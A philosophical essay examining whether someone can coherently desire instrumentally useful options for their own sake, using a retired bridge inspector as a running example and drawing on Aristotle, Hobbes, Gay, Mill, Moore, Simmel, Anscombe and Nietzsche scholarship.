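# Whether a final desire for instrumentally useful options is coherent

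## What it means to want options as an end

People usually want money, qualifications and open choices because of what these let them do. Philosophers call such a desire instrumental, and contrast it with wanting something, such as pleasure, for its own sake. They have long asked whether anyone could want useful options for their own sake. Aristotle thought wealth could not be the good that people seek, because it is only useful for getting other things. John Stuart Mill thought that a miser comes to want money itself. The question has come up again in recent theories of value, in writing on freedom, and in mathematical work on what agents with very different goals have in common.

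Take Brenda, a retired bridge inspector of seventy-eight. Her pension covers everything she buys, so she has never touched her savings, and there is nobody in particular she wants to leave them to. She pays to renew her inspector's licence every spring, although her knees stopped her climbing years ago. She keeps in touch with former colleagues who could find her work, which she would turn down. What does she want, if she will never use the savings, the licence or the contacts but would be upset to lose them?

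### Wanting a thing for its own sake

An option is an outcome or course of action that an agent could bring about from its current situation, and an option set is all the options open to the agent at a given point. Brenda's licence keeps options in her set, such as inspecting a bridge on Monday, which she could not do without it, but the licence is not itself an option. Someone might be very fond of the certificate without caring that it keeps those options open.

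A final desire is a desire for something for its own sake. An instrumental desire is a desire for something because the agent believes it will help bring about something else the agent wants. One person can have both towards the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well, partly for the child's sake and partly because he would lose sleep otherwise. Similarly, if Brenda has a final desire for options, she may also want them because she half expects to need the money. The question is whether she wants them at least partly for their own sake.

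Something can also serve a further end without helping to cause it. Someone may want to hold her tongue at a noisy drunk because that would be an instance of being civil. The same encyclopedia entry calls this a realizer desire. In *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, Tenen (2022) likewise holds that a person who values a cup of sugar as part of a future cake values it for the sake of something else. If Brenda keeps her licence because keeping it is part of being an independent woman, her final desire is for independence.

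Her behaviour will not settle the matter, because people can feel strongly about a thing, or refuse a substitute for it, whether they value it finally or non-finally. Tenen imagines a driver who slams the bonnet and scowls at a newly repaired car when it breaks down, despite having another car at home and valuing this one only for what it does. In another of Tenen's cases, Candace loses a ring that came from her partner's grandmother. She must find that very ring, yet she cares about it only for her partner's sake. On Tenen's account, the difference lies in why a person protects or acquires the thing. Someone who values it non-finally does so because she wants it to contribute to something else, whereas someone who values it finally wants to protect it, or sees reason to, without that further aim.

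If wanting a thing for its own sake meant wanting it for its internal features, then by definition neither Brenda nor anyone else could want useful options for their own sake, because options are useful only through their relations to other things. Money buys nothing where nobody accepts it, and a licence is useful only where there are bridges and an authority that recognises it.

A distinction that Christine Korsgaard drew in 1983 blocks this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* explains that a thing has final value if it is valuable as an end, and instrumental value if it is valuable as a means. Its value is intrinsic if it comes from the thing's internal features, and extrinsic if it comes from the thing's relations. Value can be both final and extrinsic. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation,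 which may well be good for its own sake, though only because of what Lincoln did with it. Korsgaard's example is gorgeously enamelled frying pans, which are good for their own sakes because of their place in people's lives. One can still hold that all final value rests on internal features, but that requires an argument beyond the meaning of "for its own sake".

What a value rests on is also distinct from what it derives from. A pleasant experience is good because it is pleasant, but an earlier version of the encyclopedia entry points out that its goodness need not therefore derive from the goodness of something else. In principle, something could likewise be good because it is useful without its goodness being derivative. But these are all claims about value, not about what Brenda desires. She could want options as an end even if they had no final value, since people do want worthless things.

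### Four readings of "she wants options"

The sentence "Brenda wants options" could report any of four states of mind.

1. *Planning.* She wants them for a known goal. The roof will need replacing in two years and the savings will pay for it.
2. *Insurance.* She wants them in case she comes to have goals she does not have now. She might fall ill, or get bored, or take up with a man who lives in Lisbon.
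3. *Usefulness as ground.* She wants them for their own sake because they are useful. The ground of a desire is the feature of a thing for which the agent wants it, and here that feature is usefulness.
4. *Usefulness as label.* She wants them for their own sake, and "useful" only tells a listener which things she wants. She wants them for some other feature, or for none she could name.

Planning is plainly instrumental. So is insurance, although people can miss this because it serves no particular goal. Brenda's further end is to have the means to whatever she comes to want. Her desire can be instrumental even if she never uses her savings, just as a householder who pays for fire insurance for forty years and never has a fire did not want the insurance for its own sake. In the story, Brenda will never use her savings, but she may not know this. If she thinks there is a one in a hundred chance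 that she will need them, that chance can explain the whole desire. Most people who outwardly resemble Brenda are probably insuring themselves.

The philosophical dispute is over the other two readings. Tenen describes a cyclist who values a bike for winning races and also appreciates the sleek, aerodynamic design that makes it fast. If that appreciation is a way of valuing the bike for its own sake, then someone can value a thing for its own sake because it is useful. Brenda might feel that way about a well-stocked bank account. Some philosophers go further and hold that being a means can give a thing a value of its own, whatever the value of the end it serves.

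A case in Pruss's *Pursuing a thing for its own sake* (2022) illustrates the label reading. A rich benefactor promises you a lot of money if you gain something of intrinsic value today. Truth has intrinsic value, so you go and find something out. You pursue that truth because it is intrinsically valuable, but your pursuit is wholly instrumental. The phrase "intrinsically valuable" picks out your target but doesn't describe what you are after, which is the money. On the same reading, "instrumentally useful" would pick out Brenda's target, but her desire for it would be final.

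Each reading has a different problem. If usefulness is the ground of her desire, it is hard to see how the desire could stop at the options, since useful things are useful for something. If usefulness is only a label for what she wants, that difficulty goes away, but it is less clear that she wants options *as options*. Suppose the authority voids her licence but lets her keep the card. She has lost what she wanted on the ground reading, but on the label reading she may be content. She need not be, though, since Pruss's truth-seeker shows that a person can track a feature closely without caring about it for its own sake.

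### What "incoherent" might mean

Critics who call a final desire for options incoherent could be making any of at least five objections, and answering one usually does not answer the others.

One complaint is that the desire has no definite content. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, Nora wants tea, and there is a fact about what would satisfy her: drinking a cup soon, say, rather than owning an undrunk cup or drinking one someday. It is unclear whether Brenda's licence gives her one option or a thousand, whether a thousand dull options would please her more than three good ones, and whose goals make an option count as useful. Some vagueness is harmless. Nora may protest if the tea is stale or laced with arsenic, but nobody concludes that she had no desire. The critic has to show that nothing about Brenda settles even the central cases. A formal measure, Alexander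 Turner and colleagues' POWER, suggests one way to make the content definite. It scores a situation by averaging how well an agent could do from it across many possible goals.

A sharper objection is that the ground of the desire contradicts its being final. Critics say that wanting a thing because it is useful is the same as wanting it for the sake of what it is useful for, and a desire cannot both have a further object and lack one. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats being "merely useful" and being "for the sake of something else" as the same defect in wealth. This objection applies only to the ground reading, but it is the one objection that would show the desire to be literally incoherent if it succeeded.

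Each new option would give Brenda some of what she wants, although others object that her desire can never be satisfied, because there is always one more option to add. Wanting to understand the world has no upper limit either, and such desires can still be satisfied more and more. Aristotle warns that desire would be "empty and vain" if we chose *everything* for the sake of something else, because the chain of purposes would never end. A final desire for options would end that chain, though one may object separately that options are a bad place to end it.

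A person who wanted nothing except open options might also act on incoherent preferences. Because taking one option often closes others, she might come to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. To know whether she would, we would have to work out what she would do at each step. This objection has little force against Brenda, who wants other things as well, such as lunch.

Finally, a critic may say that no reason can be given for the desire. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, replies that he just wants it. As Yao (2019) recounts the argument in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, listeners have to write him off as "a babbling loon" unless they can find something that he sees as desirable about having the mud. But the critic needs more than the fact that Brenda runs out of answers. Anyone asked "what's good about that?" often enough arrives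 at something that just is good, and a person who stops at pleasure has no further reason to offer either. The critic has to show that options are an unintelligible place to stop. Options look much more attractive than mud, but they are attractive because of what they can be used for, which is awkward for someone defending a desire for them as an end.

These complaints differ in how closely they bear on incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes incoherence as a clash between attitudes, as when someone intends to shop today, believes that this requires setting off now, and does not intend to set off. Responding badly to one's reasons is a different failing. Staking one's life savings on a horse race would ordinarily be irrational in that way, but the gambler's attitudes can still fit together. A desire can likewise be foolish but coherent,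 so even if Brenda is wasting her old age on renewal fees, that would not show that her desire is incoherent.

One mark of incoherence in this narrower sense is that people can agree on it while disagreeing about what is worth having. A neighbour who admires Brenda's prudence and one who pities her should be able to reach the same verdict on whether her desire is coherent. If their verdicts just follow their opinions of her life, they are arguing about foolishness instead. Incoherence also typically lies in a combination of attitudes, so a critic who finds this one desire incoherent must show either that it contradicts itself or that it conflicts with another of Brenda's attitudes.

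### A test for final desire

The usual test of whether an agent wants something as an end is whether they would still want it if they were sure it would serve no other end. Aristotle uses a version of this test when he says that people choose honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues for the sake of happiness, but also for themselves, since "if nothing resulted from them we should still choose each of them".

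The test should remove any prospect that Brenda will use her options, while keeping them useful. She has to be certain that she will never work again or need the money, and that no friend or charity will benefit from it. She also has to be certain that keeping the money and the licence will not make her feel safer, because that feeling would be a further thing she wants. But the licence has to stay valid. If she imagines that it no longer lets her do anything, the question becomes whether she wants a piece of plastic. These conditions are compatible, since people are often certain they will never do things that they could do tomorrow.

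If Brenda's desire disappears under these conditions, she was probably planning or insuring. If it remains, she may want the options for their own sake, but the test doesn't establish this. Pruss describes someone who eats fibre to prevent colon cancer, hears of a study finding that it doesn't, and keeps eating it out of "volitional inertia". He no longer eats fibre for the sake of anything else, but it doesn't follow that he eats it for its own sake, because he has lost his old reason without gaining a new one. Brenda could easily be renewing each spring out of the same inertia, after her original reason has gone.

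Pursuing a thing for its own sake therefore requires something positive, and there is no agreed account of what. Pruss suspects the notion cannot be analysed further. Tenen would at least require that the person want to protect the thing or see a reason to. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes a merely behavioural sense of wanting, which is a disposition to try to get something, from a more robust sense that involves genuine attraction. Habit can produce the first without the second. Reminding Brenda that the purpose has gone can help distinguish a leftover habit from a final desire, because the habit will often lapse once she notices, whereas a final desire never depended on that purpose.

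The test can also err in the other direction if someone applies it carelessly and removes the usefulness along with the use. According to Tenen, a number of writers think that people value heirlooms partly for their own sakes, even though they value them on condition that they belonged to a particular relative. Korsgaard similarly says that people value luxurious instruments for their own sakes, provided that the instruments are useful. If Brenda's desire is like this, it would disappear if her licence became invalid, but that would not show that she had wanted the licence for the sake of something else.

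## The case that the desire is confused or incomplete

Critics can argue that nobody could have a final desire for useful options, because its description contradicts itself. They can instead make the milder claim that a person could have this desire, but only if they also want other things.

### The argument from contradiction

The strong charge rests on three premises.

1. To be useful is to be useful for something.
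2. To want a thing as useful is to want it for the sake of what it is useful for.
3. To want a thing finally is to want it for the sake of nothing further.

If all three are true, no desire can be both final and for a thing as useful, because wanting a thing as useful always involves a further object, which a final desire excludes. The argument is about single desires rather than whole people, so Brenda may have both kinds of desire for her savings. But if the argument works, she cannot have one desire that rests on the usefulness of the savings and also has no further object.

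The first premise is hard to deny, since a key that opens nothing is not a useful key. The third restates the definition of a final desire, so the argument depends on whether the second is true.

There is a good case that the desire is confused or incomplete. Someone who has never fished, never will and knows nobody who does can agree that a fishing reel is useful for catching trout and still have no interest in it. Its usefulness attracts only people who care at least a little about catching trout. People's interest in a useful thing, as such, seems to come entirely from their interest in what it is useful for. If Brenda is attracted to her savings because they are useful, she must be interested in what they could get her, and the critic will say that this is the further object of her desire.

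But this case shows only that a person has to care about trout fishing before a reel's usefulness can appeal to her. The second premise makes the stronger claim that she wants the reel for the sake of catching trout. Imagine a retired angler who knows she will never fish again but wants a good reel on her shelf. She wants a working one, and would be disappointed to learn that somebody had stripped the gears, even though she would never have found out by using it. She wants the reel because of what it can do, but not in order to do it. The second premise confuses the ground of her desire with its aim.

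The critic can reply that the angler really wants a memento, or a piece of fine engineering. That may be right, but then usefulness only identified what she wanted, and the second premise doesn't apply to her, because it concerns people who want a thing *as useful*. So the premise can support the critic's case only on the ground reading, and even there the critic has to show that caring about what a thing is for turns every desire for it into a desire for its results.

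### Midas, the trader and the miser

When Aristotle dismisses wealth as merely useful, he is asking what deserves to be sought above everything else, which leaves open what people do seek. In the *Politics*, he complains of those who make everything serve money-getting "as if this was the only end". They use courage to get money, and the arts of the soldier and the doctor too, although the soldier's art aims at victory and the doctor's at health. His complaint assumes that people can treat money as an end, even though he regards it as a means. He therefore keeps the distinction between means and ends that G. E. Moore later accused Mill of losing.

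Aristotle explains the endless pursuit of money by distinguishing ends from means. He thinks every art pursues its end without limit, but the end limits the means. Medicine sets no upper limit to the health it tries to produce, but a doctor gives only as much of a drug as the patient's health requires. A household likewise needs only a certain amount of property, so acquiring property for a household has a limit, whereas trade has none because it takes money as its end. If a person would count no amount of money as enough, that is some evidence that she has stopped treating it as a means. The evidence is weak, though, because someone who fears an unpredictable future may also be unable to name a sufficient amount.

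The story of Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, is less helpful here than it looks, because Midas wanted gold rather than useful options. Aristotle mentions him after reporting two opinions about money: that wealth consists in having a lot of it, and that money is worth nothing, because it has value only by convention and a man with plenty of coins can still starve. Midas has plenty of gold, but he can no longer eat, and no amount of gold will buy him a meal he can swallow. If he had wanted useful options for their own sake, his wish would have been a disaster by his own standard. He is like a Brenda who is happy to keep her plastic card after the authority has cancelled the licence, so his fate is little guide to someone who would mind the cancellation.

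The German sociologist Georg Simmel describes a closer case, the miser, in *Philosophy of Money*. Simmel says that a thing has absolute value for a person if their will stops at it, and relative value if it appeals to them only as a way to realise something else. A merely relative value disappears when the person finds a better and easier means to the same end. Money ought to be the clearest case of relative value, since its only appeal is what it can be exchanged for. Yet Simmel thinks that money has become the final purpose for most people in a modern economy, and that the craving for it grows as it becomes more purely a means, because a purer means can be exchanged for a wider range of things.

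Simmel does not count people as misers because they save string, reuse burned matches or hunt for lost pins. They care about the practical use of these objects and hardly think about the price, and some of them will give away a hundred marks without hesitation but grudge a sheet of writing paper. He also argues that not every miser dreams of buying things. In the purest form of avarice, the miser wants nothing beyond the money, even in imagination. He experiences the power stored in the money as a final and fully satisfying value, and he would lose that power if he exchanged the money for some particular pleasure.

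Simmel's remarks on the word "can" explain how somebody might want options as an end. A person who can play the piano differs from one who can't in the present state of her nerves and muscles, even if she doesn't play for a year. She also needs further conditions, such as a piano, before she can play anything. Ability is thus partly a present fact and partly a matter of what would happen if those conditions were met. Somebody could want the present fact. A man may be glad that he can swim across the lake and have no wish to do it. The description of what he is glad about mentions swimming, but swimming is not his purpose in being glad, and it need not have been his purpose in learning.

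Simmel argues that desiring money as an end disappoints some people but not others. People who expect money to make them happy, and want nothing beyond it, will suffer what he calls a deadly disappointment once they have it. Their greed gives them a goal only in an "illusory and untenable fashion". But someone whose greed has become chronic, and who wants only to own money, is safe from disappointment, because money, unlike any other object, has no hidden qualities that could differ from what its owner expected. Simmel concludes that money is both the least adequate and the most adequate thing a person can pursue.

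Only the first verdict sounds like a charge of confusion, and the confusion is a false belief about what having money will be like. The contented miser matters more to the argument. If he exists as Simmel describes him, the desire cannot be contradictory, because nothing could satisfy a contradictory desire. But Simmel presents him as a type and doesn't name an actual person whose motives anyone could check. He also says that the most refined *feeling* of power sustains avarice, so a critic could say that the miser wants the feeling. And he thinks avarice is common in old age because sensual pleasures and ideals have lost their appeal by then, leaving power as the last goal. A final desire for options would then be a sad remnant of a fuller life, though it would still be a desire.

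Simmel also makes a bolder argument, which would clear the miser of any special fault. He argues that every goal people reach turns out to be a stage on the way to another, so all ends are ultimately means, and choosing one point in the series as final is almost arbitrary. Raising a means to an end is then "a much less irrational category" than it seemed, although Simmel grants that some irrationality remains in each particular case. I doubt that a defender of Brenda should accept this argument, because the fact that one goal follows another doesn't show that anybody wanted the first as a means to the second. A man can enjoy a concert and then want his supper without having gone to the concert for the sake of supper.

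### Power after power

A critic who accepts that people accumulate far more money and influence than they use still has to explain why. Thomas Hobbes gave an explanation in *Leviathan* (1651) that needs no final desire for power. He defines a man's power as his "present means to obtain some future apparent good", where "apparent" means that the good need only seem good to him. Hobbes calls some powers natural, such as strength and prudence, and others instrumental, such as riches, reputation and friends, which he describes as means to acquire more power. His definition makes the first premise of the contradiction argument automatically true of power, since something that was not a means to any apparent good would not be power.

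Hobbes also ascribes to all mankind a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He explains this desire by the need for security, although the phrase alone suggests that people want power as an end and can never have enough of it. A man may be content with moderate power, but he cannot be sure of keeping the means to live well that he already has unless he acquires more. His neighbours are in the same position, and each one's precautions make the others less safe. Kings, who have the most power, work to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad. Once they have done so, Hobbes says, they develop a new desire, perhaps for fame or for ease and sensual pleasure.

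That last observation helps distinguish the two explanations. If Hobbes is right, people should pursue power less once their position is secure and turn to other things, whereas people with a final desire for power would keep pursuing it. So the fact that frightened people endlessly accumulate power is no evidence that they have a final desire for it, and most people who have accumulated power in the past had good reason to be frightened. Hobbes also says that people want to secure the means to satisfy their future desires as well as to enjoy things once, which is the insurance reading of Brenda.

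Still, Hobbes shows only that the instrumental explanation is often sufficient. He admits that some people pursue conquest further than their security requires, because they take pleasure in contemplating their own power. A critic can treat the pleasure as their real end. But we would also expect someone who wanted power for its own sake to enjoy it, so the pleasure doesn't show which account is right.

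Unspent wealth can also bring rewards that are easy to overlook. According to a passage quoted in the commentary *Georg Simmel's Philosophy of Money* (Waggish, 2014), a rich man has influence through what he could do as well as through what he does. The German word for a fortune, *Vermögen*, also means being able to do something. People defer to the owner of a fortune even if he never touches it. If Brenda's nephew visits every Sunday because he has heard about her savings, she has an ordinary instrumental reason to keep them, though she may not mention it out of politeness.

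### What is good about having them?

The contradiction argument fails against the label reading, but the critic can still ask what Brenda sees in her options. Anscombe thought that anyone who wants something must have an answer to this question. Bond, in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes her as holding that a man must see what he wants under the aspect of some good. He can be wrong that the thing has the feature he sees in it, but that feature must really be "one of the many forms of good". Philosophers call the general doctrine the guise of the good.

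On the label reading, Brenda cannot explain her desire by saying that the options are useful, because their usefulness is not what attracts her. The critic can then ask what does. If she names something else, such as security or standing in the eyes of her old colleagues, she wants the options for the sake of that. If she names nothing, her desire is as hard to understand as that of the man who wants a saucer of mud.

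She can reply to both halves. Some of the attractions she might name are not further things that options lead to. For example, she might say that she likes being able to decide whether she works on Monday. That is a feature of having the option, and she can want the option for that feature without wanting anything beyond it, just as someone can like pleasure for how it feels without wanting it as a means to the feeling.

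But if she likes having the matter left up to her, she may not care whether anything useful would come of either choice. The licence would then appeal to her just as much if it let her inspect bridges that didn't need inspecting. Her final desire for open choices would be coherent, but it wouldn't depend on their being useful. I think the strongest objection to the label reading is that it avoids the contradiction by replacing the desire for useful options with a desire for options in general.

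The other possibility is that Brenda can name no attraction. Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, argues that Anscombe's conclusion doesn't follow in this case either. Anscombe says that when someone insists on having a thing without saying what is good about it, "we want to know what the having amounts to". Lenman agrees, but thinks the difficulty is largely grammatical. "I want a fish" means one thing in a restaurant and another on a river bank with a rod in hand, and listeners fill in the rest from what people normally want. They can't do this with a saucer of mud. But once the man says he wants somebody to bring him one and place it in his hands, they know exactly what he wants. They may think him odd, but Lenman points out that they can do so precisely because they have understood him.

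So talk of a desire would be nonsense only if we couldn't tell *what* the person wants, not if we merely couldn't see *why* anyone would want it. "I want options" has the same fault as "I want a fish", but Brenda can correct it. She can say that she wants it to be true, each Monday morning, that she could inspect a bridge for a fee if she chose, and that she could afford a ticket to Lisbon. Anyone can understand that, though it leaves open how she would compare two different sets of options.

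Anscombe also allows more exceptions than her critics tend to suggest. According to Millgram's *The Intention of Intention* (2026), she holds that an action needs "to have a point", yet she accepts that a person asked why he did something may answer "no reason". She denies that this could be the final answer for all of his actions, or even most of them. Lenman, who disagrees with her about mud, makes a similar point about a creature whose only desire is ever to go on eating plankton. He doubts that it would form the concept of a reason at all. In his view, people come to see features of things as desirable because they have many desires in stable, connected patterns.

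An unexplained attachment to options is much easier to understand in a person who otherwise acts for ordinary reasons than in a being with no other attachments. The objection here is that the desire needs other desires alongside it to make sense, rather than that it is contradictory.

### A desire that needs other desires

The most developed account of such dependence concerns Nietzsche's will to power. Reginster (2007), in *Nietzsche's New Happiness*, approaches it through boredom. Schopenhauer had noticed that people who have satisfied all their particular desires often feel that something is still missing, though nothing in particular, and he traced the feeling to a frustrated desire to desire. Reginster thinks this is nearly right, but that having a desire isn't enough to prevent boredom. A prisoner may badly want to get out and still be bored because he can do nothing about it, and people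 with plenty to do are bored when it is too easy. Reginster concludes that bored people miss having a challenge, and he reads the will to power as the desire to be engaged in overcoming resistance.

Nietzsche describes a will that looks for opponents, so it is not merely a desire to dominate others, which would be satisfied if they gave in at once. It is not a desire for options either. Reginster rejects Maudemarie Clark's interpretation of power as capacity on the same ground, since a person who wants a capacity has no reason to want a struggle as well. Brenda would be happy for the authority to renew her licence without making her fill in a form. On this reading, Nietzsche does not advocate wanting options as an end, but the structure of the desire he describes bears directly on Brenda's.

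Resistance is always resistance to something that somebody wants. A hard puzzle resists a person who wants to understand it, and a strong opponent resists a player who wants to win. "Considered in isolation," Reginster writes of the will to power, "this desire lacks determinate content." It gets its content from another desire, so he calls it second-order, meaning that its object includes a desire. To satisfy it, a person must want some definite end, meet resistance in pursuing that end, and overcome the resistance. Success then removes the resistance she needed, and she has to find a new challenge. Reginster calls this a paradox but denies that it makes the will to power self-defeating, since she satisfies it each time she overcomes something, though never once and for all.

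A desire can need another desire in this way without being incoherent. A chess player who loves a fight will be disappointed if her opponent fails to turn up and she wins by default. She had to want to win, or there would have been nothing to fight over, but she didn't want the fight for the sake of winning. The second premise of the contradiction argument seemed plausible because of the thought that if we have to mention an end to explain a thing's appeal, we must want the thing for the sake of that end. The chess player is a counterexample to that thought, because we have to mention winning to explain why the contest appeals to her, even though she doesn't want it for that end.

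Reginster acknowledges a tension in the will to power in a footnote, since wanting an end and also wanting obstacles to it looks like endorsing and rejecting the end at once. But the player's two wishes are compatible if she wants to beat someone who might have beaten her. Brenda's case is easier still. If she wants lunch and also wants to keep her ten pounds, her desires compete for the same money, which is an ordinary kind of conflict.

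In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, Harry Frankfurt argues that in a life containing only means, there would be nothing from which any of them could get its value. A thing's instrumental value derives from an end outside it, and if that end is itself desirable only as a means, its value must derive from a further end, and so on. Frankfurt also argues, in Reginster's summary, that final ends are themselves useful, because people need things to love or care about, and only something a person values for its own sake can meet that need. A person without final ends could have every ability and resource and still have nothing worth doing with them.

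Frankfurt's observation shows that a thing can be both final and useful, and even that it can be useful *because* it is final. Defenders of a final desire for options need the reverse, a thing that someone wants finally because it is useful. A man's love for his garden can do him good by giving him a reason to get up in the morning, but he loves the garden for its own sake, whether or not his love does him good. His case therefore doesn't explain how a final desire could be based on usefulness.

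Someone whose only desire was a final desire for useful options would still have one end, and it would give her things to do, such as earning, saving, renewing and making contacts. But her options could be useful to her only for getting further options, which would be useful only for getting others, like a currency that buys nothing except other currencies. Nothing would distinguish a useful option from a useless one unless usefulness were measured against some other goals. These could be other people's goals, goals she might come to have, or the range of possible goals used in a measure such as POWER.

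The dependence is also looser than in Nietzsche's case, because options, unlike resistance, can exist where nobody wants anything. Whether Brenda could inspect a bridge on Monday depends on her knees, her licence and the bridge, not on anyone's desires about bridges. An agent with no other desires could therefore have a complete desire for *options*. A goal is needed only if the options must be useful, and it need not be the agent's own goal.

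The desire's dependence on other goals therefore threatens its content only in an agent that wants nothing else and has no access to anyone else's goals. This dependence doesn't make the agent's attitudes conflict, and it doesn't leave the desire incomplete in a person who wants other things. Many coherent desires also depend on something else. A person can want to keep her promises only if she has made some, and wanting one's children to get what they want has no content if they want nothing. Brenda likes her lunch, worries about her sister's heating and would like to see Lisbon. These desires are enough to make her savings useful, even if she never spends any of the money on them.

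## The case that a means can become an end

Brenda first wanted her inspector's licence only because she could not do the job without one. If she now wants it for its own sake, her desire must have changed. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have had a theory about how such changes happen, and psychologists took up a version of it in the twentieth.

### Gay's resting places

John Gay gave an early version of the theory in a dissertation on virtue, published in 1731 as a preface to an English translation of William King's *An Essay on the Origin of Evil*. Gay was more interested in benevolence than in money. As Schneewind explains in *John Gay* (2012), Gay thought that people do everything voluntary for some benefit to themselves. But he also thought that virtue requires acting for the good of others, and he admitted that people do seem to act that way. Francis Hutcheson had attributed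 this to an innate moral sense, whereas Gay wanted to show that people acquire such motives. According to Lustila's *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism* (2018), Gay's explanation was that people come to associate the idea of their own happiness with the idea of other people's.

Gay compares conduct with reasoning. Someone checking whether a proposition is true usually stops at something she already accepts instead of tracing it back to axioms. Likewise, people usually trace an action only as far as something they take to be a reliable means to their own happiness, which Gay calls a "resting place", because they can think about only a few things at once. After relying on a resting place for long enough, they forget why they adopted it and take it for an end. Gay thinks philosophers who forget how a motive arose then call it an instinct, and he wonders why none of them has proposed a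 "pecuniary sense" to go with the moral sense.

According to Gay, people first notice the advantages of having money, which makes the thought of having it pleasant. So they want it and try to get it. Getting it gives them actual pleasure, and then they want to keep it. Eventually they stop thinking about the things money was supposed to buy and connect money with happiness directly. Some make having money their ultimate end, with no thought of using it. People can keep connecting money with happiness long after it has stopped bringing them any, and some even give up their happiness for money.

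This story combines forgetting with a transfer of pleasure, and the difference between them matters for Brenda. If she has forgotten why she started renewing her licence, she treats it as an end only by mistake, and she should let it lapse once reminded that it was for earning a living. But if having the licence has itself become pleasant to her, the reminder gives her no reason to stop, since she can know why she got it and still like having it. Gay seems to think that misers are in this second position. He calls their pleasure "phantastical", but he also says that money has become a real end to them.

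Gay adds that people often pick up these associations from others, as a son may inherit his father's vices and political party along with the estate. So a person can desire savings without ever having desired them as a means to something else. Brenda could have grown up in a house where everyone spoke of money in the bank as a good thing, and come to feel the same way before she ever bought anything.

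### Mill's heap of pebbles

Mill needs the same mechanism in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism*, where he tries to show that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. His evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, so he has to show that they desire nothing except happiness as an end. Yet people plainly desire other things, such as virtue, without thinking of any further benefit. Mill answers that a thing can start out as a means to happiness and become a part of it. He uses the example of money to show that virtue is not a special case.

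Mill writes that money was originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and was worth only what it would buy. Yet people often want to possess money more than to use it, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for what it would buy fade. At that point, he says, they want money as part of the end rather than for the sake of an end. Merely possessing it makes them happy, or they think it would, and failing to get it makes them unhappy.

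Mill's remark about fading desires would be good evidence if it held up. If Brenda wanted her savings only for what they could buy, she should care less about them as she comes to want fewer things. But Mill gives no cases, and old people have instrumental reasons to save that young people lack. They can't easily earn more, and they don't know how long they will live. A woman of seventy-eight who has lost interest in clothes and holidays may worry more than ever about the price of a nursing home.

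Mill says that power and fame become ends in the same way as money, although, unlike money, they seem to bring some immediate pleasure naturally. He thinks their strongest attraction is still "the immense aid they give to the attainment of our other wishes", and that people come to want them so intensely because they associate them with everything else they want. If that is right, the things that help with the widest range of wishes should become ends most easily. An attachment to open options would then be less surprising than an attachment to a tool with a single use, such as a tin-opener.

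But association explains only how usefulness could have caused a desire, not whether the person now wants the thing because it is useful. Suppose a miser has a mattress full of banknotes that the central bank is withdrawing. He may hurry to exchange them before the deadline, which suggests that he cares about what his money could buy, even though he will never buy anything. Or he may be content to go on sleeping on the old notes, because he has come to love the notes themselves. Mill's mechanism could produce either attitude, but only the first gives much support to the ground reading, on which Brenda wants her options because they are useful.

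Unlike Aristotle, Mill is glad that people can change in this way. He says life would offer few sources of happiness if things we were originally indifferent to could not become pleasures in their own right, and that these acquired pleasures can be more lasting and even more intense than the original ones. He objects to the love of money and power only when it does more harm than good to the general happiness. He thinks the love of virtue arises by the same process and is a blessing to everyone else. So Mill judges the miser's desire by its effects and does not treat the miser as confused.

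Mill also allows that people can pursue something out of habit, without the desire that first led them to it. He thinks the will grows out of desire but can become independent of it. People then carry on doing things they once did for a reason, sometimes without noticing and sometimes against their considered preference. With a habitual purpose, he says, "we often desire it only because we will it". That would describe Brenda if she renews out of inertia.

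Mill says in *A System of Logic* that people can continue to desire an action after they stop finding any pleasure in it. *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good* considers how this fits with Mill's claim that to desire a thing for itself is to find it pleasant. Orsi's example is a man who no longer enjoys his job or its benefits, but finds the thought of quitting painful. If even the painful thought is missing, Orsi suggests, the "desire" is only a by-product of the man's willing and doesn't explain his actions. Brenda would be upset to lose her licence, so she resembles the man who is pained by the thought of quitting. Mill holds that people can desire virtue for its own sake because being without it pains them, and the same could be true of Brenda's licence, even if thinking about it gives her no pleasure all year.

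### Whether a coin can be part of a pleasure

G. E. Moore thought Mill's talk of "parts" of happiness was contemptible nonsense. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he points out that Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Moore argues that coins are not in anybody's mind, so they can't be part of anybody's pleasant feelings. If we may call coins part of those feelings, he says, we may as well say that a cab-horse is indistinguishable from St Paul's Cathedral.

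According to Moore, Mill holds that money is desirable only as a means but admits that people desire it for its own sake. Since Mill takes what people desire as his guide to what is desirable, he has to conclude that money is desirable as an end after all. Moore argues that Mill then tries to hide the contradiction by treating a means to an end as though it were a part of that end, and so destroys the distinction between means and ends that his own hedonism depends on.

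Moore is right about the coins, but his objection does not show that the miser's desire is incoherent. He says that Mill failed to distinguish an end in the sense of what people desire from an end in the sense of what is desirable. Once the two senses are separated, there is no contradiction in saying that a miser desires money as an end although it is worth having only as a means. The contradiction was in Mill's proof, and the coherence of the miser's desire does not depend on that proof.

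Henry Sidgwick had already offered a kinder reading. He thought that Mill was writing loosely, as one may in a popular book, and noticed that the same passage also calls these things "sources" of happiness. Sidgwick took Mill to be contrasting a person who values money only as a means of buying other things with a miser who gets pleasure just from knowing he has it, without any thought of spending it.

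This removes the pleasant coins from the example, but it may also remove the miser's desire for money as an end. If he wants the pleasure of knowing that he is rich, then money is a means to that pleasure, much as a theatre ticket is. His desire would differ from an ordinary shopper's only in that he doesn't have to spend the money to get what he wants.

Suppose the miser's accountant offers him a deal in which the accountant keeps the whole fortune and sends forged statements every month, and the miser forgets that he agreed. Believing that he is rich will be as pleasant as before. If that pleasure is all he wants, he has no reason to refuse, and he should accept if the accountant adds a small box of chocolates. A miser who is appalled by the offer wants to have the money, not just to feel that he has it. Some real misers might accept, but it is hard to believe that they all would.

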